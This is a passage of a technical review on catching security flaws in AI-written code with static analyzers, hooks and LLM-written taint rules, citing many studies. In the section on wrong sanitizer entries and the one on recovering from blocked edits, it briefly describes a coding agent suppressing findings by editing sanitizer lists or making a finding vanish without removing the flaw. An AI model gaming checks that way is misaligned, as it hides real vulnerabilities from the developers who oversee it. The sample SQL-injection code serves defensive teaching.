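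This rule has two limits that matter for AI-generated code. If an assistant adds a page without the `needs_user` mark, the automaton checks nothing there. The state also records only that somebody has logged in, so the rule would not catch a page that lets one customer read another's balance. A team could add an event for the ownership check, but the state is tied to a point in the program, not to a particular account, so checking one account number would also permit a query for a different one.

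### The size of the rule files

Reiss's resource files for his eight test projects ranged from 16 lines for *personalblog* to 298 for *snipsnap*. The web server's file had 73. Besides security rules, the files specify which library code FAIT should skip and how it should handle reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose classes and methods by name while it runs. Reflection is the main reason *snipsnap* needed so many lines. The *roller* project, which has about as much code, needed only 46.

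The seven Securibench projects could share most of their security annotations. Reiss replaced their web framework with a library of 11 simplified classes and annotated that library once, in its own resource file:

- 24 annotations mark information that a malicious user could control.
- 12 mark calls that run SQL.
- 10 mark output to web pages.
- 7 mark calls that open files.

He added none to the projects' own code, although he marked their sanitizers in the individual resource files. A company whose applications all use one framework could save effort the same way.

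But line counts understate the work. Reiss also had to write a program that generates calls to every page of each application, because FAIT otherwise treated many dangerous flows as impossible. He did not report how many hours this took, and as FAIT's developer he knew the file format better than any customer would.

### The same rule in Semgrep and CodeQL

A Semgrep taint rule lists sources and sinks as code patterns. This one covers the same three inputs as Reiss's annotations, for a standard Java web application:

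```yaml
rules:
  - id: request-data-in-sql
    mode: taint
    languages: [java]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Request data reaches a SQL query. Use a parameterized query.
    pattern-sources:
      - pattern: (HttpServletRequest $R).getParameter(...)
      - pattern: (HttpServletRequest $R).getQueryString()
      - pattern: (HttpServletRequest $R).getCookies()
    pattern-sinks:
      - patterns:
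          - pattern: (java.sql.Statement $S).executeQuery($Q)
          - focus-metavariable: $Q
```

Names that start with a dollar sign match any expression, and the last line restricts the sink to the text of the query. Joining a visitor's text into a string and passing that string to `prepareStatement` is just as dangerous, but Semgrep will miss it until someone adds a second sink. The rule also has only one kind of taint, so if the team listed `escapeSql` under `pattern-sanitizers`, both `q1` and `q2` would pass.

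CodeQL separates the query for a type of flaw from the descriptions of the libraries involved. For JavaScript, as *Beware of the Unexpected* (2023) explains, the queries for command injection and path traversal share the same sources, such as web request parameters. They differ in their sinks, which are calls that run commands in one case and file operations in the other. A team that only needs to describe its own functions can add rows to a table and leave the queries alone. Suppose the bank's developers run SQL through their own method, `Db.run`:

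```yaml
extensions:
  - addsTo:
      pack: codeql/java-all
      extensible: sinkModel
    data:
      - ["com.bank.db", "Db", true, "run", "(String)", "", "Argument[0]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

With this row, CodeQL treats the first argument of `run`, in the class `Db` or any subclass, as a sink for SQL injection. Similar tables describe sources and library methods that pass data along. For a new type of flaw, the team has to write a query in CodeQL's language.

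Even specialists leave gaps in these descriptions. *InspectJS* (2021) presents a tool that infers sources and sinks. The tool found an entry missing from CodeQL's handwritten description of Mongoose, a JavaScript database library, and CodeQL's maintainers have since added it.

### Rules written by language models

Language models can now do part of this work. In a tool called IRIS, the model only labels a project's functions as sources or sinks, and fixed templates turn the labels into CodeQL queries. *Less Is More* (2026) cites the original evaluation, in which IRIS with GPT-4 found 55 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, compared with 27 for CodeQL.

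Li and colleagues reran IRIS on 105 known Java flaws of four types. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

| Tool | Flaws found (of 105) | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, standard rules | 17 | 211 | 8% |
| IRIS with GPT-4 | 43 | 801 | 5% |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | 33 | 443 | 7% |
| Claude Code, no rules | 82 | 275 | 30% |

With the model's labels, CodeQL found roughly twice as many flaws, but most warnings were still wrong. The true share of correct warnings may be somewhat higher, since the researchers counted a warning as correct only if it matched a known flaw. The newer model raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer flaws. Results also depend on how the model gets its information. IRIS lists every function that the project imports or defines and has the model label each one. In another tool, LLMDFA, the model guesses likely sources and sinks from a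 few examples. With GPT-5.4, LLMDFA found only 1 of 39 flaws, mainly because the guesses did not match the functions that the projects used.

The agent Claude Code did best by reading the projects directly. Custom rules may still be worth writing, because an agent has to read the code again after each change, whereas an analyzer can apply a finished rule after every edit without calling a model.

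Writing a complete query is harder for a model than labelling functions. QLCoder gives a model the description of a known vulnerability, along with the code before and after the repair, and asks for a CodeQL query that detects the flaw. According to *Less Is More*, all of QLCoder's queries compiled but only 53.4% succeeded. The results in *QLCoder* (2025) suggest that success depends on the type of flaw. The tool succeeded in 45 of 70 cases of path traversal, code injection and SQL injection, which are typical taint problems, but in only 2 of 10 cases involving authentication, authorization or permissions. Ten cases is a small sample, but the difference is plausible because the code alone may not show who should have access to what.

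*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that develops rules from scratch for Joern, an open-source analyzer. In each round, the model edits its rules and runs them on a collection of programs. A second model then reviews the findings and points out likely false alarms and missed flaws. The first model can change the rule or dispute the criticism. Neither model sees the correct answers.

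The researchers illustrate the process with SQL injection. A first rule flags any call to `execute` that receives tainted data, so it raises a false alarm on a parameterized query. The improved rule checks only the first argument, which holds the text of the query.

On 1,230 Python test programs, the finished rules had an average precision of 78% and a recall of 73%. Their F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.74. CodeQL scored 0.30 with its standard rules and 0.70 after a model tuned them using the correct answers. The test programs are artificial, and both models' training data may have included similar ones. In a small trial on 12 real projects, rules based on code from before a vulnerability appeared caught 10 of 19 later vulnerabilities. Each run on the test programs cost hundreds of dollars, but the resulting rules work without a model.

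### Wrong sanitizer entries

The main objection to custom rules is that someone has to write and maintain them, and a mistake in them can hide real flaws. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) says that maintaining rule collections takes a lot of work because they need new adjustments whenever a project's style or structure changes. Models greatly reduce this work, as the results above show, but they help less with mistakes, especially in the list of sanitizers.

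A function wrongly listed as a source causes false alarms, which somebody will probably notice. A function wrongly listed as a sanitizer removes findings from every path that passes through it. Suppose the bank lists `escapeSql` and an assistant later suggests this query:

```java
String q = "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE id = " + escapeSql(id);
```

A visitor who enters `1 OR 1=1` gets every balance. This input contains no quotation marks, so `escapeSql` leaves it unchanged, yet the analyzer treats the result as safe. Resource file entries that speed up the analysis carry a similar risk. When an entry makes FAIT skip a method, the analysis stays sound only if that method affects the data as FAIT assumes.

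Models fairly often exclude real vulnerabilities along with false alarms. In the experiment by Melo and colleagues, the rule-writing model removed 665 findings that the critic had called false alarms, and 97 of them (15%) were real vulnerabilities. One published repair to a rule for injection into XPath, a language for searching XML documents, shows how this can happen. The repair is meant to exclude queries whose input the program has escaped. But the condition, as printed, excludes every call in a method that contains an escape code in any of its strings, so a method that escaped one value but not another would pass.

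Automatic checking can catch some errors in drafted rules. In *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026) had a model describe how data moves through complex methods in six Go projects, so that a taint analyzer could use the descriptions instead of analyzing the methods. A separate program then tried to prove that each description included every possible flow. It succeeded for 93% of 2,535 methods and failed for 5%, all in one project. For the rest, it found no missing flow, but the code used features that weaken the proof. A code change can invalidate a proof, so the check has to run again after each change. The check took between 2 and 141 seconds per project.

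However, this method cannot confirm that a sanitizer works. The output of `escapeSql` depends on its input, so a correct description shows data flowing through it, whether or not the function makes that data safe for a particular query. If the same model writes the code and the rules, it may make the same error twice, for example by using `escapeSql` in a suggestion and then listing it as a sanitizer.

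It therefore makes sense to let models draft sources and sinks but to have a person approve each sanitizer and each method that the analyzer will skip. An agent should not be able to change these entries, since it could easily suppress a finding by adding one. Tests can support the reviewer. *ARQ* (2026) refines CodeQL queries for C and C++ using small test programs whose behaviour it has confirmed by running them. Similarly, a team could keep two programs for each sanitizer, one that uses it safely and one that is vulnerable to attack. After every rule change, the team would check that the analyzer flags only the vulnerable one.

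## Where can the check stand between the model and the developer?

The bank's rule for SQL injection can match only when the source, the join and the sink are all in the code, and a half-written suggestion often lacks one of them. A later check can analyze more code, and people will usually wait longer for it. But by then the developer or agent may have built on the flawed code, which makes the repair bigger.

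A tool can check generated code at five points:

| Point | Code available to the analyzer | Time available | What the check can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each generated line | The file up to that line | A fraction of a second per line | Send the line back |
| On the finished suggestion, before display | The project with the whole suggestion inserted | Under a second for a completion, several seconds for a chat reply | Hide, annotate or send back |
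| On an agent's edit, through a hook | The project, including the agent's earlier edits | Seconds, because an agent makes many edits | Block or send back |
| At acceptance | The project with the code the developer actually took | About a second before the code goes in, or a few seconds afterwards | Annotate or ask for confirmation |
| At commit or in a pull request | The complete change | Minutes | Block, annotate or send back |

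The times are rough estimates of how long a delay people will tolerate, not technical limits. A *hook* is a program that an agent's software runs automatically at a fixed step, such as just before the agent writes a file.

### From the first line to the commit

A check after each generated line can stop a flaw before the model writes more code that depends on it. In the bank's balance lookup, however, the tool reports the flaw one line late. The second line joins the visitor's name to the query, but nothing dangerous happens until the third line runs the query. The tool then has to discard both lines and have the model start again from the join. The pauses also add up, so the line-by-line method that Lunghi and colleagues tested took several times as long as the model alone.

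Once the suggestion is finished, the tool can analyze it as a whole before showing it. If the analyzer reports a flaw, the tool can hide the suggestion or send it back to the model. Hiding it is quick, but after a false alarm the developer sees no suggestion and can't tell that one was withheld. Sending it back takes at least one more round of generation, which is often too slow for ghost text because the developer keeps typing and the suggestion no longer fits. A chat reply allows more time for another round.

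An agent's edits are easier to check in that nobody is waiting for each one and the whole project is on disk, so an analyzer can follow data from one file to another.

A developer may accept only some of the lines an assistant suggests, in which case an earlier check of the whole suggestion no longer applies. A check at acceptance covers the code that enters the file. But waiting several seconds after pressing Tab to accept code would annoy most people, so it is more practical to insert the code immediately and mark any problem shortly afterwards.

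Editor extensions for ordinary code already work this way. According to Semgrep, its extension scans the current file as the developer types and on each save, and a scan typically takes a few seconds. The extension follows data only within one function, so it would miss the bank's flaw if the join were in a helper. GitLab, another host of shared code, decided to run its editor check on a remote server. GitLab's *SAST IDE Integration ADR 001* explains that the first version would scan one file at a time to limit the overhead of accessing the data remotely.

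At commit, the change is complete and a few minutes' wait is normal. Semgrep gives a typical scan time of under five minutes for a commit or a pull request. These scans follow data between functions, but only within one file. A commit is also rather late to check an agent's code. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) makes this point about outdated libraries. The usual update tools detect an outdated library only after a developer has pushed it to the shared project, whereas an agent builds and runs code with it straight away. Similarly, an agent could call a flawed function from five other places before committing.

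### Incomplete code

The earlier points share a problem, which is that the code may not be valid yet. Suppose the assistant has written this much of the balance lookup:

```java
String name = request.getParameter("customerName");
ResultSet rs = connection.createStatement().executeQuery(
    "SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name
```

A person can already recognize the flaw, but the statement is unfinished, so Java's compiler rejects the file. FAIT updates its results only once the code compiles again, and CodeQL is built for complete files in a complete project.

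Chan, Kharkar and colleagues at Microsoft (2023), in *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, ran all of CodeQL's JavaScript security queries on about 6.7 million code fragments that developers were still writing. CodeQL flagged only about 1,284 of them. More than 58% of the findings were for two types of flaw whose queries need little context. CodeQL found SQL injection, code injection and three other common types in fewer than one fragment per million. Findings may be rare partly because most code is not vulnerable, but their concentration in two types suggests that CodeQL missed many flaws.

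One remedy is to check the suggestion in a hidden shadow copy of the project. The tool inserts the suggestion there, adds any missing closing brackets and runs the analyzer as if the developer had accepted it. If the developer rejects the suggestion, the tool discards the copy. This works well, but it fails when the developer has left another part of the file half-written or when the suggestion calls a function that the assistant has yet to add.

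Another remedy is to check only the part that parses. The tool cuts the code off after the last complete statement, closes any open blocks and analyzes the rest. In the fragment above, this leaves only the line that reads the name, so the tool can't report the flaw until the assistant completes the query. Checking a partial program can also raise false alarms about steps that haven't been written yet. For example, code that reserves memory without releasing it may release it a few lines later. But later code can't fix an injection flaw, because the query has already run by then. A tool that checks partial code should therefore report tainted data at a sink immediately, but hold back findings about missing steps until the function is complete.

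The remaining option is to replace the analyzer with a model trained to recognize vulnerable code, because a model can process code that does not parse. Chan and colleagues built such a detector.

### Microsoft's edit-time detector

Chan and colleagues trained their detector on CodeQL's findings. They collected more than 500,000 vulnerable snippets in seven languages from LGTM, a GitHub service that had run CodeQL on public projects. About four fifths were in JavaScript or Python, and only 137 were in Ruby. To imitate code in mid-edit, they split each block that contained a flaw at a random character before the flaw. The detector received the two parts separately and learned to classify the second, using the first as context.

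The team compared six versions based on three language models and chose one that started from CodeBERT, a small model for code. With fewer than 100 million parameters, it could respond within milliseconds, whereas a larger model might have responded after the developer had moved on.

For the main test, the researchers collected 100 vulnerable examples from pull requests that fixed them, and checked each one by hand. Nearly half were SQL injections. They added 906 short pieces of code from projects in which CodeQL had found nothing. On this set, the detector had a precision of 59% and a recall of 63%. A much larger OpenAI model, asked whether the code was vulnerable and given six examples in the prompt, had a precision of 49% and a recall of 75%. Another OpenAI model, given no examples, found 98 of the 100 flaws, but only 11% of its warnings were correct.

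The chosen detector raised about 44 false alarms in this test, where a tenth of the snippets were vulnerable. Flaws are probably rarer in everyday code. If one snippet in a hundred were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

The researchers also used the detector as a filter for AI-generated code. They took 29 Python scenarios from an earlier benchmark, each designed to elicit a particular flaw, and added 11 in JavaScript. Four language models each wrote 25 completions for every scenario. The detector discarded the completions it classified as vulnerable, and CodeQL checked the rest. The table counts a scenario as vulnerable if CodeQL flagged at least one of its completions. It leaves out scenarios for which CodeQL could not analyze any completion, usually because of syntax errors.

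| Model | Scenarios judged, no filter | Vulnerable, no filter | Scenarios judged, with filter | Vulnerable, with filter | Reduction in the vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7 | 7 (100%) | 7 | 2 (29%) | 71% |
| code-cushman-001 | 25 | 25 (100%) | 19 | 5 (26%) | 74% |
| code-davinci-002 | 26 | 24 (92%) | 20 | 7 (35%) | 62% |
| text-davinci-003 | 27 | 21 (78%) | 24 | 2 (8%) | 90% |

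The reduction of about 90% is the best of four results, and the others range from 62% to 74%. For the three OpenAI models, the filter also removed every usable completion in three to six scenarios, so a developer would have received nothing in those scenarios. This count excludes smaller losses, because a scenario stays in the table even if only one of its 25 completions survives.

A more serious weakness is that the detector was trained to reproduce CodeQL's findings, and the experiment then measured how many CodeQL findings remained. If CodeQL misses some form of SQL injection, the detector has no examples to learn it from, and the experiment doesn't count it when it gets through. If CodeQL wrongly flags a safe pattern, discarding that pattern counts as an improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model can reproduce many of CodeQL's findings on short pieces of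 code, but much weaker evidence of how many real flaws the filter removed. The pull request test is a better guide to that because people had confirmed the flaws, and the detector missed 37 of 100.

Microsoft also put the detector into a Visual Studio Code extension that had about 100,000 daily users and sent the developer's unfinished code to the model after every keystroke. The 6.7 million JavaScript fragments came from this extension over three months from November 2022. When the team set the detector to flag about 1% of fragments, it flagged up to 90% of those that CodeQL had flagged.

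The detector flagged one percent of the 6.7 million fragments, or 67,000, but CodeQL had flagged only about 1,150 of those. The other 66,000 or so might be real flaws that CodeQL could not recognize in unfinished code, or false alarms. Nobody checked, so the detector's precision in production is unknown. Successive keystrokes also produce nearly identical fragments, so the totals may count the same flaw many times.

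Chan and colleagues call the production result a "vulnerability reduction rate" of 89.64%, although their introduction puts it at 80%. The figure is best understood as the share of CodeQL's findings that the detector also flagged, because the evaluation they describe runs both tools over stored code fragments. The evaluation does not compare developers who received warnings with others who did not, or track whether anyone changed their code, so the figure does not show that developers ended up with safer code, despite its name. The researchers left the long-term effect on developers for future work.

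GitHub Copilot may also filter suggestions before the developer sees them. Checkmarx's *GitHub Copilot Security* describes a machine-learning filter that suppresses suggestions with patterns such as SQL injection. Checkmarx sells security tools and did not build Copilot, so this is weak evidence of what the current version does.

### Blocking an agent's edit with a hook

Hooks give a team a way to connect its own analyzer to an agent. In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook runs before the agent uses a tool, such as the one that writes files, and can stop it. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the tool has succeeded. It cannot undo the edit, but it can send a message to the model. Following the format in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the bank could check every edit before it reaches the disk:

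```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-edit.sh",
            "args": [],
            "timeout": 20,
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The bank would write the script `check-edit.sh` itself. Each edit would then go through these steps:

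1. Claude Code passes the proposed edit to the script.
2. The script inserts the edit into a shadow copy of the project, and the analyzer updates its results.
3. If there is no new finding, the script ends with exit code 0, and the edit continues to the usual permission check.
4. If there is a finding, the script prints it as an error message and ends with exit code 2. Claude Code cancels the edit and returns the message to the model, which can try again.

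The last two settings in the file cover timeouts and failures. By default, Claude Code gives the script ten minutes, and the edit goes ahead if the script runs out of time, crashes, or ends with exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems. An analyzer too slow for the project would therefore let every edit through. Setting `onFailure` to `block` prevents the edit in these cases, but then every crash or timeout stops the agent's work.

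This hook also misses changes that an agent makes with terminal commands, because it covers only the two tools that write files.

Changes that span several files are harder to check. If the agent renames `balanceQuery`, the project does not compile until the agent has also updated the callers, so an analyzer such as FAIT cannot check the first edit in isolation. The script would have to let such edits through, and a second hook could check the combined change when the agent finishes its reply. Claude Code also allows a hook at that point, and the hook can make the agent continue working.

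A hook is a more reliable way to run the analyzer than a written request to the model. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions in a project file, which are advisory, from controls that the software enforces. However, anyone who can edit the project's settings file can delete a hook from it. Administrators can prevent this by installing hooks centrally, where users cannot switch them off.

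Sharma and colleagues tested a blocking hook on outdated libraries, a simpler problem than insecure code. Their tool, YUL, looks up every library an agent is about to add and blocks the edit if the version is out of date or the library does not exist. It also checks terminal commands that install a specific version. The error message gives the version to use. Across 60 tasks, with three runs of each, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to add an outdated version in 42 runs and ended with the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ended with the latest release in 52 of 54 such runs (96%).

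These results show that an agent can recover from a blocked edit. But the hook can supply the one correct version of each library from a public registry, whereas a taint finding seldom comes with such an exact repair. A model can also make the finding disappear without removing the flaw. Success rates are therefore likely to be lower for security findings.

### What three products do in late 2026

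Anthropic, GitHub and Semgrep each offer automatic security checks for coding agents. The descriptions here come from the companies' own documentation, and the figures for speed and benefit are their claims.

| Product | When the check runs | Method | What happens after a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, security guidance plugin | After each file edit | Text patterns | The model receives a warning |
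| | After each reply | A separate model call reviews the changes | The model receives the findings |
| | When the agent commits or pushes | A separate model call also reads the surrounding code | The model receives the findings |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Before the agent finishes its pull request | CodeQL, checks for vulnerable libraries and leaked passwords, and a model's review | The agent tries to fix the problem |
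| Semgrep Guardian | After each file edit | Semgrep's rules | The agent decides whether to rewrite the code |

The Claude Code plugin is optional. Anthropic's *Security Guidance* page lists 241,800 installations and describes a scan that runs before an edit takes effect, but Anthropic's detailed documentation places the scan after the edit. The scan looks for patterns that cover risky calls such as `eval`, which runs text as code. Each pattern produces only one warning per file in a session, so if the agent removes one call to `eval` and later adds another to the same file, it gets no second warning.

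The patterns are too simple to find most injection flaws, so Anthropic leaves those to the model reviews. The review after each reply covers up to 30 changed files, including files that the agent changed through terminal commands. It can send findings back at most three times in a row. The review at commit also examines callers and sanitizers. It runs at most 20 times an hour and ignores commits that developers make themselves. Both reviews start without the conversation that produced the code, so that conversation can't bias them toward the original approach. But by default both use a Claude model, which may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. None of the three checks can block an edit or a commit, and Anthropic recommends adding a separate hook for strict enforcement.

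GitHub's check comes later but uses a data-flow analyzer, CodeQL. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) introduced the check for Copilot's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers. The checks are free and on by default, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). Project administrators can switch off individual checks, for instance if CodeQL takes too long. Since April, the tools have run in parallel, which saves 20% of the time according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extended the checks to other agents that work on its site, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

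GitHub promises that the agent will try to resolve any problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the pull request will be free of them. The checks are also part of the cloud service. For Copilot CLI, which runs in the developer's own terminal, GitHub's *Application card* lists permission prompts as the main safeguard. A developer approving an edit there has no CodeQL result to consult unless the team has set up its own scan.

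Semgrep Guardian is the closest of the three to a fast static check on every edit. Semgrep (2026) claims that it runs more than three million scans a week and that 95% of them finish in under five seconds. It also reports that one unnamed customer prevents over 180 critical issues a week, but that number presumably counts Semgrep's own findings, and it is unknown how many were real flaws.

Semgrep's marketing piece *Automatically secure the code your agents ship* describes Guardian as blocking code that violates a team's policy, but according to Semgrep's technical documentation, Guardian scans the file after the agent has written it, and the agent then decides whether to regenerate the code. The scan is also less certain to run with some agents than with others. In July 2026, Semgrep noted that Codex and Copilot had no hook after a file edit, so Guardian ran only if the model called it.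 Semgrep has since released plugins for both.

Guardian is fast partly because it leaves out some checks. Semgrep advises teams to run quick checks during the agent's session and heavier ones later, and its example puts cross-file taint rules in the later stage. If the bank followed that example, a flaw split between `Queries.java` and `BalancePage.java` would go unnoticed until the code reached the shared project's automatic checks.

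## How much vulnerable code do assistants write, and how much do analyzers catch?

Checking a suggestion before accepting it helps only when the suggestion contains a flaw and the analyzer finds it. Published flaw rates for current models range from about a quarter to three quarters of results, mostly because studies use different tasks and methods of judging whether code is secure.

### How often current models write flawed code

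Veracode, which sells code scanners, tests new models several times a year on 80 short programming tasks. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes five tasks for each combination of language (Python, Java, JavaScript or C#) and flaw type. The flaw types are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which an attacker's text creates false entries in a log file. The prompts do not mention security, and Veracode uses its own analyzer to determine whether the code has the flaw.

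In October 2026, 18 models passed an average of 62% of the tasks, so 38% of the results had a flaw. In July, 11 models had averaged 56%. The best score rose by one point in a year, from 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025) to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol (Veracode, 2026). Veracode (2026) calls 73% a record but gives the previous high as 68%, not 72%.

The increase in the average pass rate is also uncertain because the table combines the July rates from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) with the October rates that Vonk (2026) quotes in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

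| Flaw type | Passed in July | Passed in October |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

Each flaw type has the same number of tasks, so the October column should average 62%. Vonk points out that it averages only 50.4%, and Veracode has not published a weighting that would explain the difference. The July column averages about 49%, so by this measure the models improved by about one point rather than six. Java remains the weakest language, with a 31% pass rate, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three.

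Veracode judged the code with its own analyzer, so false alarms count as flaws and missed flaws count as passes. The true rate could be higher or lower than 38%, and Veracode has a commercial interest in reporting a high rate. The log injection result is especially hard to interpret because models may nearly always log text without cleaning it first, or the analyzer may also be flagging log entries that no attacker could abuse.

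Ilya Kabanov used a stricter measure when he gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. He counted a result as a success only if the program worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Some tasks asked for a short piece of code, and others asked for a change to an open-source project that once had a real vulnerability. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83% to 95% of the programs worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and were secure. Checkmarx, which also sells security tools, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Lagonsin does not say how Kabanov judged security, so an analyzer's errors may affect these rates too.

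Kabanov also tried to improve the results without an analyzer. Telling the model to follow security best practice raised the share of code that was both working and secure by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the open-source projects. Having it first list the possible attacks raised the share to between 43% and 49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computing as generating the code alone. In several cases, the model included the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code. An outside check could therefore be useful even for flaws where the model can identify the defence.

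Both studies used tasks in which a particular flaw is easy to make, so these figures don't measure the flaw rate of everyday suggestions. A request to rename a variable or change the colour of a button gives a model little opportunity to introduce a flaw.

### Comparison with human-written code

Real projects give a better idea of everyday work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings in the changed files. Commits added 0.47 findings per 1,000 new lines when an agent had written practically all of the code, 0.15 when the developer and the agent both contributed, and 0.12 when the developer wrote everything.

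The agents' rate is almost four times the human rate, but the agents may not have caused the whole difference. Developers may give agents different kinds of projects, or different parts of a project, from those they write themselves. Commit size may also have distorted the comparison. The rate for all commits together was 0.13, barely above the human rate. If that figure pools all the new lines, agent-written commits supplied only a few percent of them, although they came from 41% of the sessions, so the human-written commits must have been very large. If some of them consisted of copied or automatically generated files, this would have lowered the human rate.

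Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made a more direct comparison. They had three families of models write new versions of open-source functions from written descriptions, which gave 787,562 pairs. In Python and Java, Semgrep reported more findings, and more severe ones, in the AI versions than in the originals. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the AI versions had fewer severe memory-safety findings. The AI functions were about half as long, which makes the higher number of findings in Python and Java more striking. Their length may also partly explain the result for C, since shorter code has fewer places for a memory error.

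The models in that comparison are older than those developers use now. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks that they had selected for their tendency to produce problems. About a third of its results had security findings, but ordinary functions would probably have fewer.

Experiments with developers have given mixed results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites one in which people with access to an assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and another that found no significant difference. AI-written code is probably less secure than human-written code in languages such as Python and Java, but the size of the gap is uncertain because both large comparisons relied on Semgrep and counted its findings as flaws.

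### What a check by hand shows

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine 2025 studies of AI-generated code and found that eight had used an analyzer to evaluate the code.

Researchers examined 1,080 Python programs by hand to test how reliable analyzers are. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticizing and revising its own drafts. One reviewer labelled every program as vulnerable or secure, and a second independently labelled one program from each task. The two agreed almost completely (Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). By these labels, 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

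| Analyzer | Programs flagged | Precision | Recall | Reports that matched the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 40% | 52% | 54% | 65% |
| CodeQL | 20% | 67% | 34% | 61% |

Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs but wrongly flagged about as many secure ones, so the total it flagged was almost exactly right. A study that used Semgrep to decide which programs were vulnerable would have reported nearly the correct flaw rate while misclassifying more than a third of the programs. With CodeQL, it would have reported 20%, about half the true rate. Veracode's analyzer could produce similar errors, since its accuracy on Veracode's own tasks is unknown.

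The last column makes both tools look better than they are, because calling all 1,080 programs secure would also have matched 61% of the labels. Its figures may be slightly off, since the published precision and recall imply matches of about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL. Recall is more useful here because it measures the share of vulnerable suggestions a check could stop.

Running both analyzers would help only a little. Firouzi and Ghafari report that both tools flagged the same 30% of the vulnerable programs. The two tools together therefore found about 58%, four points more than Semgrep alone.

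One of the missed flaws was in a program that should redirect visitors only to addresses at example.com. The program compares each address with a pattern, but `https://example.com@evil.com` can pass. A browser treats the part before the @ as a user name and opens evil.com. GPT-4o frequently offered this code as secure, and neither analyzer reported the flaw. Because the program contains a check, detecting the flaw requires working out that the check is wrong.

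These results come from one older model and from short programs. The reviewers also looked only for the flaw each task was meant to provoke, so a program they labelled secure could contain a different flaw. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

### Recall on whole applications

Analyzers find an even smaller share of the flaws in complete applications. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, tested 15 scanners on 26 small, human-written Python web applications with deliberate flaws, made for teaching and competitions. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps (safe code that looks dangerous) by hand. A finding counted as correct if it gave the right file, an acceptable CWE number and a line within ten lines of the flaw. The table shows eight of the scanners.

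| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Rules | 20.5% | 17.5% |
| Snyk Code | Rules and data flow | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| SonarQube | Rules | 61.1% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General language model | 92.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General language model | 77.4% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 78.5% | 49.8% |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Language model with a security process | 60.5% | 7.7% |
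| Kolega.Dev | Specialized security product | 38.8% | 80.9% |

Semgrep's recall on whole applications was about a third of its recall on GPT-4o's short programs. One likely reason is that data in an application passes through several functions and files. Another is that the labels include every kind of flaw, even a missing login check on a page that its author left open on purpose. All three rule-based tools ran with their default settings, and custom rules might have found more. But the low figures are consistent with the Java test described earlier, in which CodeQL's standard rules found 17 of 105 known flaws (16%).

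The rule-based tools did poorly even on flaws that data-flow rules can describe. They found 32% of the SQL injections and 24% of the command injections, compared with 95% and 83% for the general language models. But these applications are public, so the models may have been trained on them and perhaps on published solutions. The gap could be smaller for a company's private code.

Pellew and Raza develop Kolega.Dev, the scanner with the highest recall, and also wrote the labels, so its lead needs independent confirmation, which their published labels and results make possible. Their preferred score gives recall nine times the weight of precision. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first and Kolega.Dev sixth.

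A language model scanner would raise recall but would be hard to run after every edit. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 scans cost $83 per 100,000 lines of code, and the model finished only 23 of the 26 applications. The model could read only the changed code and its surroundings, as the reviews in Anthropic's plugin do, but these results do not show how many flaws it would find that way.

### Whether findings disappear when the flaw does

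To help a model repair its code, an analyzer must also distinguish the flawed version from the repaired one. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, tested this on human-written C and C++. They collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of code from 1,116 projects, dating from 2016 to 2025. They ran three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one of Semgrep, and counted the findings in the files that each repair changed.

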